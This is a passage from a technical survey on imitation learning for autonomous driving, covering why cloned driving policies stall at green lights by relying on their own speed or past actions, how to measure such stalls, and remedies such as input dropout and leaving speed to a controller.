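The problem is even harder if the recordings omit the light altogether but the policy will see it on the road. Imagine a log in which cars drive on at 30% of junctions. It could come from an expert who goes on green in a town where 30% of lights are green, or from one who goes on red in a town where 30% are red. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that imitation can then be catastrophically wrong. This holds when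 the missing fact determines which action is good but not how the world responds to it, and when its frequency in the recordings is unknown. A traffic light fits this description because it doesn't affect how a car responds to its pedals. Camera recordings normally avoid this extreme because they show at least some of the lights.

### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

Hidden information can also explain why a history policy repeats itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, consider an expert who knows some context $c$ that the learner has to infer from the history $h_t$. In the recordings, the expert's past actions are good evidence about $c$. A learner that has only studied recordings therefore estimates

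$$p(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{k<t} \mathcal{T}(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, c)\; \pi^E(a_k \mid s_k, c),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of the next state. Once the learner is acting for itself, the past actions are its own and reveal nothing about $c$ beyond their effects on the state. The factor $\pi^E$ should then drop out, but the cloned policy keeps it.

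Suppose the context is the color of a traffic light, with red and green equally likely beforehand, and each reading of the light is independently correct 95% of the time. The expert brakes on red and presses the throttle on green in 99% of frames. A car is standing at a light that stays green, but the policy misreads the first frame as red and brakes. Every later reading is green, and each one multiplies the odds of green by 19. However, the policy also counts each of its own braking actions as evidence of red, which divides the odds by 99. Its estimate of the chance of green is therefore about 1% at the second frame and keeps falling. If it did not count its own actions as evidence, the estimate would be 50% at the second frame and 95% at the third.

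If the expert were right in only 90% of frames, each braking action would divide the odds by just 9, and the policy would come to favour green within half a second. Swamy and colleagues found similar thresholds in a simulated game with five levers, one of them correct. For some settings, a small change in the noise made the cloned learner pick a lever at random and pull it forever, so it was right in a fifth of the games, even after 2,000 pulls. A learner trained on the results of its own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback was at all informative.

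This explanation combines the two accounts. The policy lacks information that the expert had, and its own actions produce histories that mean something different from the expert's. Swamy and colleagues describe the result as covariate shift caused by missing context, and they class the problem studied by de Haan and colleagues as covariate shift without missing information.

### Where the remedies differ

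Both accounts predict low error on held-out recordings and a car that stalls when the policy drives. Both also support letting the policy drive during training and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. De Haan and colleagues treat this as an intervention, while Spencer and colleagues treat it as a way to supply the missing coverage. In the stopped-car example, it would add many frames of a car stalled at a green light, each labeled with throttle as the correct action, which would change the policy's best guess about what to do when stopped.

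The recommendations differ if no expert is available to answer questions. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator and giving more weight to recorded situations that it visits more often than the expert did. This helps if the network has neglected those situations. It would not help with a 95% accurate reading, because all 19.5 stopped frames with a green reading look alike to the policy and would gain weight together, so throttle would still be right in only 24% of them. Giving more weight to the frames in which the expert pulls away changes that share, because it separates frames by what the expert did.

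If the problem is causal confusion, the first thing to consider changing is the inputs. Without the speed input, the example policy would have to rely on the light alone, so the car would restart, but the policy could no longer take its speed into account. A better view of the light would reduce the confounding at its source. Neither change would help much if the recordings contain no frames of a car pulling away, or if a large enough network would have learned the right rule from the existing inputs.

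### Later attempts to join the accounts

Recent work has mostly stopped arguing over the name and asked who can see the confounder. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon,$$

where $u_t^o$ is something the expert sees and the learner does not, and $u_t^\varepsilon$ is noise hidden from both, such as gusts of wind that disturb the state as well as the action. To remove the noise, their method predicts the current situation from a history that ends $k$ steps earlier, before the present noise began, and trains the policy on these predictions. In a simulated ticket-pricing task, ordinary cloning scored close to a random policy, with or without history, and the new method came closest to the expert. It did less well as the noise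 lasted longer. It also requires the noise to add to the action in the simple way shown and to fade within a known number of steps.

A poorly visible traffic light belongs to $u_t^o$, so removing the noise would not cure inertia. Shao and colleagues also try to fit the brake-lamp example into their scheme by treating the hazard on the road as noise hidden from both the expert and the imitator, but the driver brakes because the hazard is visible. They acknowledge that the observations contain the confounder, at least implicitly, in the problems studied by de Haan and colleagues and by Spencer and colleagues. Spencer and colleagues hold the same view.

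In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) provide the best evidence that choosing the right inputs matters but is not enough. They trained simulated robots to walk through mazes in a hidden wind that disturbed both their movement and a compass. The expert did not use the compass, but its readings correlated with the expert's turns. Policies that used every available input almost never reached the goal, because the wind behaved differently when they were in control. Cloning from a causally chosen set of inputs, without the compass, achieved 88.9% of the expert's success in a medium maze of about 300 steps. This fell to 71.2% in a large maze of about 700 steps, because small errors carried the robot away from the expert's paths. Methods that combined the same inputs with practice in the maze reached about 90% on average across all tasks. Removing an input may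 help less in driving, because a speedometer is harder to do without than a compass that the expert ignores.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* gives the most sceptical recent assessment. It reviews earlier work and concludes that each instance of the problem has needed its own fix, unless the developers could keep asking an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another, whatever one calls the problem.

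The paper adds its own example, in which a small network learns to correct the actions of a large robot model. The network is trained to predict the human operator's action minus the model's action. If it receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and learn the operator's entire behaviour from scratch. The paper proves that this amounts to behaviour cloning and argues that no amount of data removes the shortcut. With unlimited corrections, however, a clone of the operator would act correctly. The shortcut is harmful because only a handful of corrections are available, which is the kind of limit that Spencer and colleagues blame.

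The copycat problem and inertia look alike at a traffic light, but the finding about transfer implies that a method that stops a policy from repeating its previous action may leave it just as reliant on the car's speed. The method therefore needs a separate test on a stopped car.

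## Detecting inertia and telling it from errors of vision

Testing for inertia has to begin in closed loop, because a low error on recordings does not show that the car will restart after a stop. The tester lets the policy drive a set of routes, counts the episodes in which the car stops and never restarts, and then looks for the cause. A car that mistakes a green light for a red one looks the same from outside as a car that stays put because its speed is zero. Better vision should correct the first error, but in the second case the policy may already recognize the light correctly.

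### Counting stalls

Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as lost to inertia if the car stood still, without any attempt to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. Samsami and colleagues, in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, required almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before the limit and set no condition on the throttle.

Both rules appear to concern the last seconds of an episode, so they miss a car that stands for 20 seconds at each of three green lights and then drives on. The throttle condition rightly excludes a car that is stuck against a kerb with the throttle applied. But it also excludes a policy that keeps the car stationary by applying a little throttle and more brake, which training with squared error can produce. The 15-second rule counts both cases.

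Neither threshold is long enough to exclude an ordinary wait. Suppose a red light lasts 30 seconds, the car arrives just as it turns red, and the time limit falls at a random moment of the wait. The car will have stood for at least 8 seconds in 73% of cases and for at least 15 seconds in half. A longer threshold excludes more ordinary waits but misses more of the cars that stall shortly before the time limit.

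In a simulator, it is better to count the seconds when the car stands still but should be moving. CARLA provides the state of every traffic light, and a scripted expert can supply the right action for any situation the policy reaches. Wen and colleagues used the expert this way to measure the squared difference between its actions and the policy's during the policy's own drives. The difference was 0.11 for a history policy that also received the speed and 0.40 for one that did not. One could use the same kind of log to find every second when the expert would press the throttle but the car stays still.

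Total standing time is a poor measure of inertia. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) measured it for eight driving systems on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA test with 220 short routes. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's true state succeeded on 91% of the routes but stood still (at most 0.1 m/s) 20% of the time. Two learned planners succeeded on 70% and 71% of the routes, but one stood still 7% of the time and the other 32%. A tester should therefore compare a policy's standing time with the expert's on the same route.

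Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that the benchmark's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent stationary. The score is computed second by second, and a stationary car never jerks, so a stalled policy can score well.

### Reporting collisions beside stalls

A policy can avoid every stall by never stopping. Samsami and colleagues tested such a baseline, which followed its planned path at constant speed. It never stalled, but 71% of its trips ended in a collision. One variant of their own model stalled in 77% of trips in the training town and collided in 4%. They add the two rates into a single error rate because a policy that presses the throttle more readily stalls less but collides more. The sum prevents a policy from scoring well just by driving recklessly, but it counts a collision as no worse than a stall, so a report should also give the two rates separately.

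Collisions also distort the count of stalls by cutting episodes short. Chuang and colleagues tested a single-frame policy and a history policy, both without speed as an input, in dense traffic under familiar conditions. The single-frame policy collided in 76% of episodes and ran out of time in 11%, while the history policy collided in 30% and ran out of time in 36%. Among episodes without a collision, the single-frame policy ran out of time in 46% and the history policy in 51%, so most of the apparent difference in stalling disappears.

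*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) lists timeouts and blocked vehicles in separate columns of its CARLA results, which is more informative than a single figure for timeouts.

A driver can get a higher overall driving score for the wrong behaviour. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) varied the gap between two parked cars from wide to fully closed. When the gap was too narrow, one learned driver pushed through with contact in all 12 runs and averaged a driving score of 52.2. Four others stopped in at least 11 of their 12 runs and averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, but another driver that pushed through averaged 36.1.

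Their alternative measure uses scenes in which measurement has established whether the car should go or stop:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{should go}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{should stop})\big)$$

A policy that always stops scores one half, and a policy that always goes scores at most one half. The same design would suit traffic lights. The car would start from rest at the stop line, half the time with a red light and half with a green light and a clear road. It needs to start from rest because a car that arrives at speed on green can drive through without having to pull away. Bulat and colleagues count passing after the time limit as a failure, which would also penalise a car that restarts much too late.

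### Asking why the car stands

Cultrera and colleagues, in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a policy will also wait indefinitely if it mistakes part of the scene for a red light or a pedestrian. To separate such cases from inertia, they examined 50 episodes in which their own policy had stalled at a traffic light. They compared the image in front of the stalled car with images from training, as the policy's network represents them:

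1. The image network processes a set of training images. It divides each image into 72 patches and describes each patch $i$ by a list of numbers $y_i$, called its features. The researchers store these lists.
2. For a stalled car, they select the patch $p$ to which the policy gives the most weight, or attention, and take its features $f_p$.
3. They search the store for the nearest neighbours, meaning the training patches with the smallest distance $\lVert f_p - y_i \rVert$.
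4. They look up which objects those training patches contain, using labels from the simulator.

If the selected patch shows a green light and its nearest neighbours show red ones, the network represents the green light much as it does a red one. Among cars stuck at a green light, the neighbours contained a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. In the remaining 23%, the neighbours showed no such reason to stop, so these cases are the best candidates for inertia.

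These shares may not hold for an ordinary cloned policy. Cultrera and colleagues trained theirs on the reasons for stopping, and it stalled much less often than their baseline, so errors of vision may account for an unusually large part of the stalls that remained. The unit behind the percentages is also unclear. Since 3% of 50 episodes would be one and a half episodes, the unit is probably something smaller, such as frames.

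The training data could also bias the search. A store built from the 600-frame recording would contain 295 close views of red lights and only 5 of green ones, so a green light's neighbours could be mostly red even if the network separated the colours fairly well. Cultrera and colleagues show a successful departure in which all the neighbours were green lights. This is reassuring, but one example is not enough to estimate how often that happens. A tester should run the same search on many successful departures and compare the percentages.

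Even a true resemblance to red lights does not prove that poor vision is the original fault. A policy that can predict the expert's braking from the car's speed gains little in training from telling red and green apart, so the shortcut may have caused the weak vision. The search also does not show that the misread light kept the car standing, since a policy that relied only on speed would have stayed stopped whatever the features were.

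People who see a driverless car stall on a public road know even less about the cause. The car may have misread the scene or relied on its speed, but it may also have lost its connection or stopped on purpose after detecting a fault. Such an incident counts as evidence of inertia only if the operator reports the cause.

### Changing one input at a time

A tester can find out whether an input affects the decision by changing that input alone and comparing the outputs. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) does this with obstacles, running the same policy in 24 reconstructed scenes with and without an added stationary car. The rate of front collisions rose from about one in four without the car to about four in five with it. Because the scenes were otherwise identical, the added car must account for the increase.

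Chuang and colleagues designed such a test for history policies. Their policy received the current image and six earlier ones. They replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that nothing moved from frame to frame and the car seemed to be standing. They used only recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy, given the real images, chose to drive on. The result is the share of these frames in which the policy switched to stopping:

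$$\frac{N\big(v>0,\ \pi(\tilde{o})>0,\ \pi(\tilde{o}')=0\big)}{N\big(v>0,\ \pi(\tilde{o})>0\big)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $v$ is the car's speed, $\tilde{o}$ is the real series of images and $\tilde{o}'$ is the series of copies. The plain history policy switched in 40.88% of cases. Training with extra weight on changepoints reduced this to 22.96%, and the researchers' own design, which limits what the policy can learn about its previous action, reduced it to 16.18%.

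The current image was the same in both versions, so the policy must have switched because the motion had disappeared. However, the copies also freeze the rest of the traffic. A lorry that was pulling away now seems to be parked in the lane, and stopping behind it could be right, so even a sound policy might score above zero. The test also uses only cars that were moving, so it shows that a policy can stop a car because the car appears to be standing still, but not whether it will restart a car that has really stopped.

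The equivalent test for a speed input uses recorded frames in which the car is moving on a clear road and the policy presses the throttle. The tester sets the speed to zero, leaves the image unchanged, and counts how often the policy releases the throttle. In the 600-frame example, a policy that follows the speed rule would release it in all 300 moving frames. A policy that presses the throttle whenever the car is moving or it reads the light as green restarts after a stop, and would release the throttle only in the 15 frames where it misreads the light. This sound policy scores 5% rather than zero, so the tester needs to know how often a policy misreads lights to judge its result.

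If a history policy also receives the speed, the tester should change the images and the speed together so that they agree. *CausalVAD* (2026) feeds false speeds to a planner and argues that a sound model should become less certain or less accurate when the speed conflicts with the car's change of position.

Planners that output waypoints need a different criterion. A car travelling at 8 m/s covers 24 metres in three seconds, while a car that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 9 metres. A planner whose speed input is set to zero should therefore plan a shorter path, and only a path that stays at the starting point suggests inertia. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports a large rise in path error for one planner after its speed input was set to zero, which shows that the planner depends on speed but not necessarily that it has inertia. *Beyond the Leaderboard*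 (2026) similarly notes that test scores in general can fall without showing whether a policy has become more or less cautious, and recommends checking the direction in which the plan changes.

The most direct test starts from an actual stall. The tester saves the policy's input while the car is stopped at a green light with a clear road, then makes two edited copies. The first raises the speed to, say, 3 m/s and keeps the image unchanged. The second keeps the speed at zero and makes the green light larger and brighter.

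| Output with speed raised | Output with clearer green light | Likely reason for the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Brake | The policy relies on its speed |
| Brake | Throttle | The policy misread the light |
| Throttle | Throttle | The evidence for green was too weak to outweigh the zero speed |
| Brake | Brake | Something else, such as a pedestrian who is not there |

The tester should also raise the speed at a red light, where the policy ought to keep braking. If the policy presses the throttle instead, it is following the speed rather than the light. In an extreme case, the images may hardly affect the driving. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested a driving agent built on a vision-language model by replacing its camera images with contradictory scenes, and the agent's driving scores barely changed.

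Editing camera images convincingly takes a lot of work. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids this by using a planner that receives the true positions of cars, pedestrians and traffic lights instead of images, so its mistakes cannot be errors of vision. The planner still learned a false rule about roadworks. When the researchers removed the cones but left the warning sign in place, it no longer steered around the obstacle. A tester could also train a second version of a stalling policy on the true state of the traffic light. If that version stalls too, poor vision cannot be the whole explanation.

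Researchers can also edit the network's internal representation of the scene instead of the image. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) did this with the predicted paths of nearby vehicles, sometimes introducing an error and sometimes correcting one. The car's own plan changed in 113 of 181 cases. Correcting the representation of a misread light in the same way would show whether the misreading caused the stall, which the nearest-neighbour search cannot show.

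### Measuring how repetitive the driving is

A log of a policy's actions is enough to measure how much it repeats itself, whereas changing its inputs requires access to the policy. Wen and colleagues let a policy drive, trained a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone, and measured the squared error on drives the network had not seen. A low error means that the policy's past actions largely predict its next one. The error was 0.01602 for the expert, 0.00966 for a history policy that also received the speed, and 0.00741 for one that did not. Both policies were therefore more repetitive than the expert they had copied.

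There is some evidence that the measure is related to how well a policy performs. In the earlier work by Wen and colleagues, a method that made the policy's actions less predictable also raised its reward in all six simulated control tasks.

Less predictable actions are not always better, however, and the aim should be to match the expert. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) divide the expert's prediction error by the policy's, so a value above 1 indicates too much repetition. The two driving policies above would score about 1.7 and 2.2. In simulated tasks with robot arms, Torne and colleagues found values above 1 for policies that output an action directly, but far below 1 for diffusion policies, whose actions depended too little on earlier ones. Diffusion policies produce an action by removing noise from random numbers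 step by step.

The measure cannot separate inertia from errors of vision. A car that stands for a minute because the policy mistook a green light for a red one repeats the same action throughout, and so does a car that stands because the policy has learned to stay stopped when its speed is zero. The result also depends on the route, because any driver is predictable on an empty straight road. The expert and the policy therefore have to drive the same routes.

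### Repeating the training

All of these results can vary widely between policies trained in the same way. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies with different random seeds, so that they differed only in chance elements such as the order of the examples. In dense traffic, in a new town with new weather, one policy crashed into other vehicles much more often. The other completed more routes, but it ran out of time more often and tended to stop where nothing threatened it. Testing only one policy would have suggested either that the method causes collisions or that it causes inertia, depending on which policy was tested.

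They also trained the same model 12 times and report that its success rate in dense traffic could vary by up to 42%. When they started from a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, the variation fell from 23% to 4% in an empty town, but only to 38% in dense traffic.

Many studies train each policy only three times, which may be too few to show a change in stalling. In dense traffic under familiar conditions, Chuang and colleagues' plain history policy ran out of time in an average of 36.1% of episodes (standard deviation 14.5 points), compared with 23.3% (standard deviation 7.6 points) for their own design. With three training runs each, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so random variation between seeds could explain it. Their improvement in completed routes is much clearer.

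The drives should also be repeated, because Bulat and colleagues found that a fixed seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA. Telling a stall rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 430 episodes per policy, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three passes over the 25 routes of a NoCrash task give 75 episodes. Adding routes helps more than adding passes, since a policy that stalls at a particular light will probably stall there again.

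## Choosing whether the policy sees its speed and its past

If tests show that a policy stalls because it relies on its speed, the obvious remedy is to delete the speed input, but the policy needs it to judge how hard to brake. To stop within a distance $d$ from a speed $v$, a car must decelerate at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

To stop before hitting a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs to brake at 2.5 m/s², but a car travelling at 5 m/s needs only about 0.6 m/s². A single camera image looks much the same in both cases, so a policy without a speed input has to give one response, which will be too gentle for the faster car or too harsh for the slower one.

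### What the speed input is worth in dense traffic

Wen and colleagues measured this trade-off in their 2021 study. They trained single-frame and history policies on CARLA100, with and without ego speed as an input, and tested them in the dense traffic of NoCrash. The history policies saw six past frames as well as the current one. These are the average success rates over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

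| Policy | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 42.7% (8.7) | 9.2% (2.4) |
| History | 33.0% (4.2) | 25.7% (1.0) |

Without the speed input, the single-frame policy lost more than three quarters of its successes, while the history policy lost less than a quarter. Past frames clearly help a policy without a speed input. They seem to harm a policy that has one, but this is less certain because the 9.7-point gap is only about 1.7 standard errors.

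Wen and colleagues suggest that the car's own speed may be the main information missing from a single image in CARLA100, where most recordings come from light traffic. If so, past frames would add little information for a policy that already receives the speed, but they would give it a shortcut. Even with their own method, which gives changepoints more weight in the loss, the history policy did only as well as the single-frame policy when both received the speed.

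These success rates do not count stalls, and removing the speed input probably does not prevent all of them. The single-frame policy that Chuang and colleagues tested had no speed input, yet it often ran out of time. A single image can suggest that the car is stopped, for example when the stop line is just in front of the bonnet. All the policies in the table were also trained to estimate their speed from the images, so plain behaviour cloning might give different figures.

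### How a history policy works out its own motion

Deleting the speed input does even less to remove the shortcut from a history policy, because successive frames reveal the speed. If $x_t$ is the car's position along the road and $\Delta t$ the time between frames, then

$$v_t \approx \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad a_t \approx \frac{x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Two frames are enough to estimate the car's speed, and three are enough to estimate its acceleration, which largely reveals the pedal the driver was pressing. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 5 m/s moves half a metre between frames, so nearby objects shift visibly in the image. It is even easier to detect that the car is stopped, because the frames are almost identical. A network can probably learn to detect this before it learns to read a distant traffic light.

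Planners that receive a map instead of camera images can have the same leak. Guo, Jing and colleagues describe it in *CCIL* (2023), where they train a planner on recorded city driving without giving it any information about the car's own past. Map-based planners usually place the car at the origin of the map. If the map from each past moment uses the car's position at that moment as its origin, parked cars appear to slide backwards as the car moves forward, and the planner can infer the car's speed from this apparent motion.

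To blur this clue, Guo and colleagues shift the origin by a random amount, chosen separately for each past moment, and point the map's main axis at the destination instead of along the car's heading. They tested the effect in closed loop on 25-second scenes in which all other vehicles repeat their recorded movements:

| Map coordinates | Collisions | Off-road | Uncomfortable acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
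| Centred on the car, near its heading | 11.3% | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| Centred on the car, towards the destination | 7.1% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| The same, with a random shift (standard deviation 1) | 3.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| The same, with a random shift (standard deviation 2) | 3.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| The same, with a random shift (standard deviation 3) | 3.4% | 0.5% | 7.4% |

"Off-road" means more than 2 metres to the side of the human driver's path, and the last column gives the share of time steps with an acceleration above 3 m/s². The shifts are presumably in metres. Shifts that hide more of the car's motion make the car drift off course less, but they also make the ride rougher.

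### Early reports that history hurts

Both Wen and colleagues and de Haan and colleagues trace the warnings about using history to Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005), who built a half-metre-long off-road truck that learned from a human driver to avoid obstacles. Its network predicted only the steering angle, from a single pair of left and right camera images. Their work is therefore relevant to the use of history in general, but not to whether a stopped car will restart.

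The best-known figures come from Wang, Devin and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V for *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Two policies with the same network design saw the scene from above, but only one also saw the path the car had just taken. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
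|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 (1.79) | 1.30 (0.78) |
| Collisions | 6.49 (5.72) | 3.38 (2.55) |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better. It cannot normally fall below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm. The policy that was given its past path predicted the expert's actions better but needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove.

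De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The pattern fits that claim, but the spreads in brackets are wide. Wang and colleagues also report that adding maps and attention to individual objects hurt their cloned policies. A map contains no trace of the driver's previous action, so at least some of the harm from extra inputs must have another cause. Wang and colleagues expected history to be useful to policies trained by planning or reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from the consequences of its actions.

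Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale explain the danger most concretely in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), which describes a planner that has driven a real car for the self-driving company Waymo. The planner takes as input a map of the car's surroundings, on which a trail of dots shows where the car has been over the past eight seconds. In a recording of a stop at a stop sign, the dots get closer together as the driver brakes. A network can therefore learn to stop only when the trail shows that the car is already slowing. When this network drives, nothing makes the car start slowing, so it runs the stop sign.

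The inertia problem is the reverse case, in which the trail has shrunk to a single dot and nothing starts the car moving.

### Hiding the inputs at random

Bansal and colleagues kept the trail but hid it in a random half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. This is a form of dropout, which randomly removes part of a network's input or internal signals during training. Without the trail, the network can predict the stop only from other evidence, such as the sign.

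However, dropout does not prevent the shortcut. A flexible network can learn to use the trail whenever it is visible and fall back on the scene when it is not, and the trail is always visible when the policy drives.

The 600-frame example shows what has to happen for dropout to work. Suppose training hides the speed in half the frames. Where the speed is visible, the best guess for a stopped car with a green reading is still to brake. But the frames with hidden speed push the network to read the light well. If this raises its reading accuracy above the 98.3% threshold, the best guess changes to throttle even where the speed is visible. A network too small to learn separate rules for the two cases might also apply the light rule from the hidden-speed frames to the visible-speed ones.

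A drawback of hiding the car's trail of past positions is that the planner no longer knows how fast the car is going. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the planner's prediction of the car's next position therefore spreads out along the road. They regard this spread partly as an advantage, since one can pick a faster or slower path from the range.

Their experiments do not measure the effect of dropout, because every version of the planner they tested used it. The final version stopped correctly in 20 scenes with a stop sign and drove on when they removed the sign from the same scenes. But the developers had also trained it with artificial deviations from the expert's path and penalties for collisions, and had cut long stationary stretches out of the recordings. Dropout did not keep the cars from getting stuck either. The simplest version, which had dropout but not the other additions,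 sometimes stayed behind a parked car it could have passed, and the final version occasionally got stuck when edging past obstacles at low speed.

Guo and colleagues provide the missing measurement, using their own planner and hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples:

| Car's past positions | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible in training | 20.3% | 19.2% |
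| Hidden in 50% of training examples | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| Never given, in training or driving | 3.3% | 0.6% |

Dropout cut the off-road rate by about three quarters but collisions by less than a third, and leaving the input out worked much better. The researchers cite the inertia problem as one of their reasons for removing the car's past from the input, but they do not count stalls. Stalls may have caused some of the collisions, because the replayed vehicles follow their recorded paths without reacting and will drive into a car that has failed to pull away.

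Wen and colleagues report that hiding past frames at random brought almost no improvement in CARLA, so the benefit does not carry over to every policy.

### Hiding the speed itself

The current speed can mislead a planner even if it sees nothing of the past. Cheng, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) with nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving that comes with a closed-loop simulator. Their planner receives the map, the traffic lights and the positions of other road users, and outputs a path for the next eight seconds. They varied what it knew about its own car and tested it on 280 scenes of 15 seconds each. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

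| Information about the car | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| The same, plus speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| The same, plus speed and acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| The same, plus speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| All of these, with 75% dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

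The planner that saw its past motion had the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Adding speed to the position and heading inputs raised the open-loop score by 5 points but lowered both closed-loop scores by about 4.

For the last row, Cheng and colleagues converted each quantity into a separate list of numbers. During training, they removed each list with a probability of 75%, except those for position and heading, which they always kept. The planner therefore saw its speed in a quarter of the training examples. If the removals were independent, speed, acceleration and steering angle were all missing in 42% of all training examples.

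The size of the benefit is less clear than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, the version with all the inputs and no dropout scores 83.2 and 74.8 in closed loop, instead of 83.3 and 77.5. Depending on the baseline, dropout added about 3 points in replayed traffic and between 3 and 6 in reacting traffic. A comparison of dropout rates shows a larger rise in replayed traffic:

| Dropout rate | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
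|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 77.3 | 74.1 |
| 25% | 89.1 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| 50% | 89.1 | 83.7 | 77.5 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

However, the scores in the row without dropout are the same as those Cheng and colleagues report for a planner trained without random disturbances to the car's state. The disturbances may therefore account for part of the rise from 77.3 to 86.5. Still, based on the three rows with dropout, a high rate seems to work better than a low one, at least in replayed traffic.

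The scores also combine collisions, progress, comfort and other factors, so they do not measure inertia separately. The researchers' most direct evidence of a shortcut concerns steering. In one left turn, they changed only the steering angle given to the planner, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, and the planned path left the road. With dropout, the path was much less sensitive to such changes.

### Leaving the speed to the controller

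Removing the speed input was disastrous for the single-frame policy in CARLA but improved the planner in nuPlan. This is probably because the CARLA policy operates the pedals itself, while the nuPlan planner leaves them to a controller that receives the car's speed. In the lorry example, the planner can output a path that ends behind the lorry, and the controller then brakes as hard as the current speed requires.

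Guo and colleagues built their system around this division of labour. Their policy predicts positions $\hat{p}_t$ without any direct information about the car's motion. A controller then starts from the true position, speed and acceleration and looks for a smooth path $p_t$ that minimises

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert p_t - \hat{p}_t \rVert^2 + \eta_\omega \omega_t^2 + \eta_\alpha \alpha_t^2 + \eta_a \lVert a_t \rVert^2 + \eta_j \lVert j_t \rVert^2 \Big).$$

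The first term keeps the path close to the prediction. The others, weighted by $\eta$, penalise the turning rate $\omega_t$, its rate of change $\alpha_t$, the acceleration $a_t$ and the jerk $j_t$ (the rate of change of acceleration). Without this step, collisions rose only from 3.3% to 3.8%, but the share of uncomfortable time steps rose from 4% to 89%. The controller mainly smooths an already sensible prediction into a path that a car can follow.

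A fixed rule that uses the speed in this way cannot learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. If the planner places the car 10 metres further on, the controller will move it, whatever its current speed. For a policy that outputs waypoints, removing the speed from the planner and keeping it in the controller is therefore a simple option to test before trying dropout. In the nuPlan comparison, the planner with only position and heading scored 86.0 in closed loop with replayed traffic, nearly as high as the planner with 75% dropout, which scored 86.5. On a set of harder scenes, the dropout planner scored higher in replayed traffic (72.7 against 68.4) but slightly lower in reacting traffic (61.7 against 63.1).

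Cheng and colleagues nevertheless prefer dropout, arguing that a planner with no information about its motion faces an ambiguous task. In the same scene, a fast car and a slow one should follow different paths over the next few seconds. Without that information, the planner has no basis for choosing between these paths, and no controller can correct for this afterward.

Both planners received the state of the traffic lights as data, not from images, so misread lights cannot explain why information about the car's motion made them perform worse. This supports the view that the problem comes from situations that are rare or missing in the training data, at least for planners of this type. A camera-based policy may also misread the lights.

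### How a planner without a camera can win an open-loop test

Researchers have often compared camera-based planners in open loop on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. They usually measure the average distance between the planned and recorded positions one, two and three seconds ahead. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested this measure by training a small network on the car's past path, speed and similar data, with no camera or laser scanner. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of camera-based planners.

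Simple arithmetic explains how this is possible. A planner that knows its speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ can assume that the acceleration will stay the same and predict a position

$$x(t) = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2.$$

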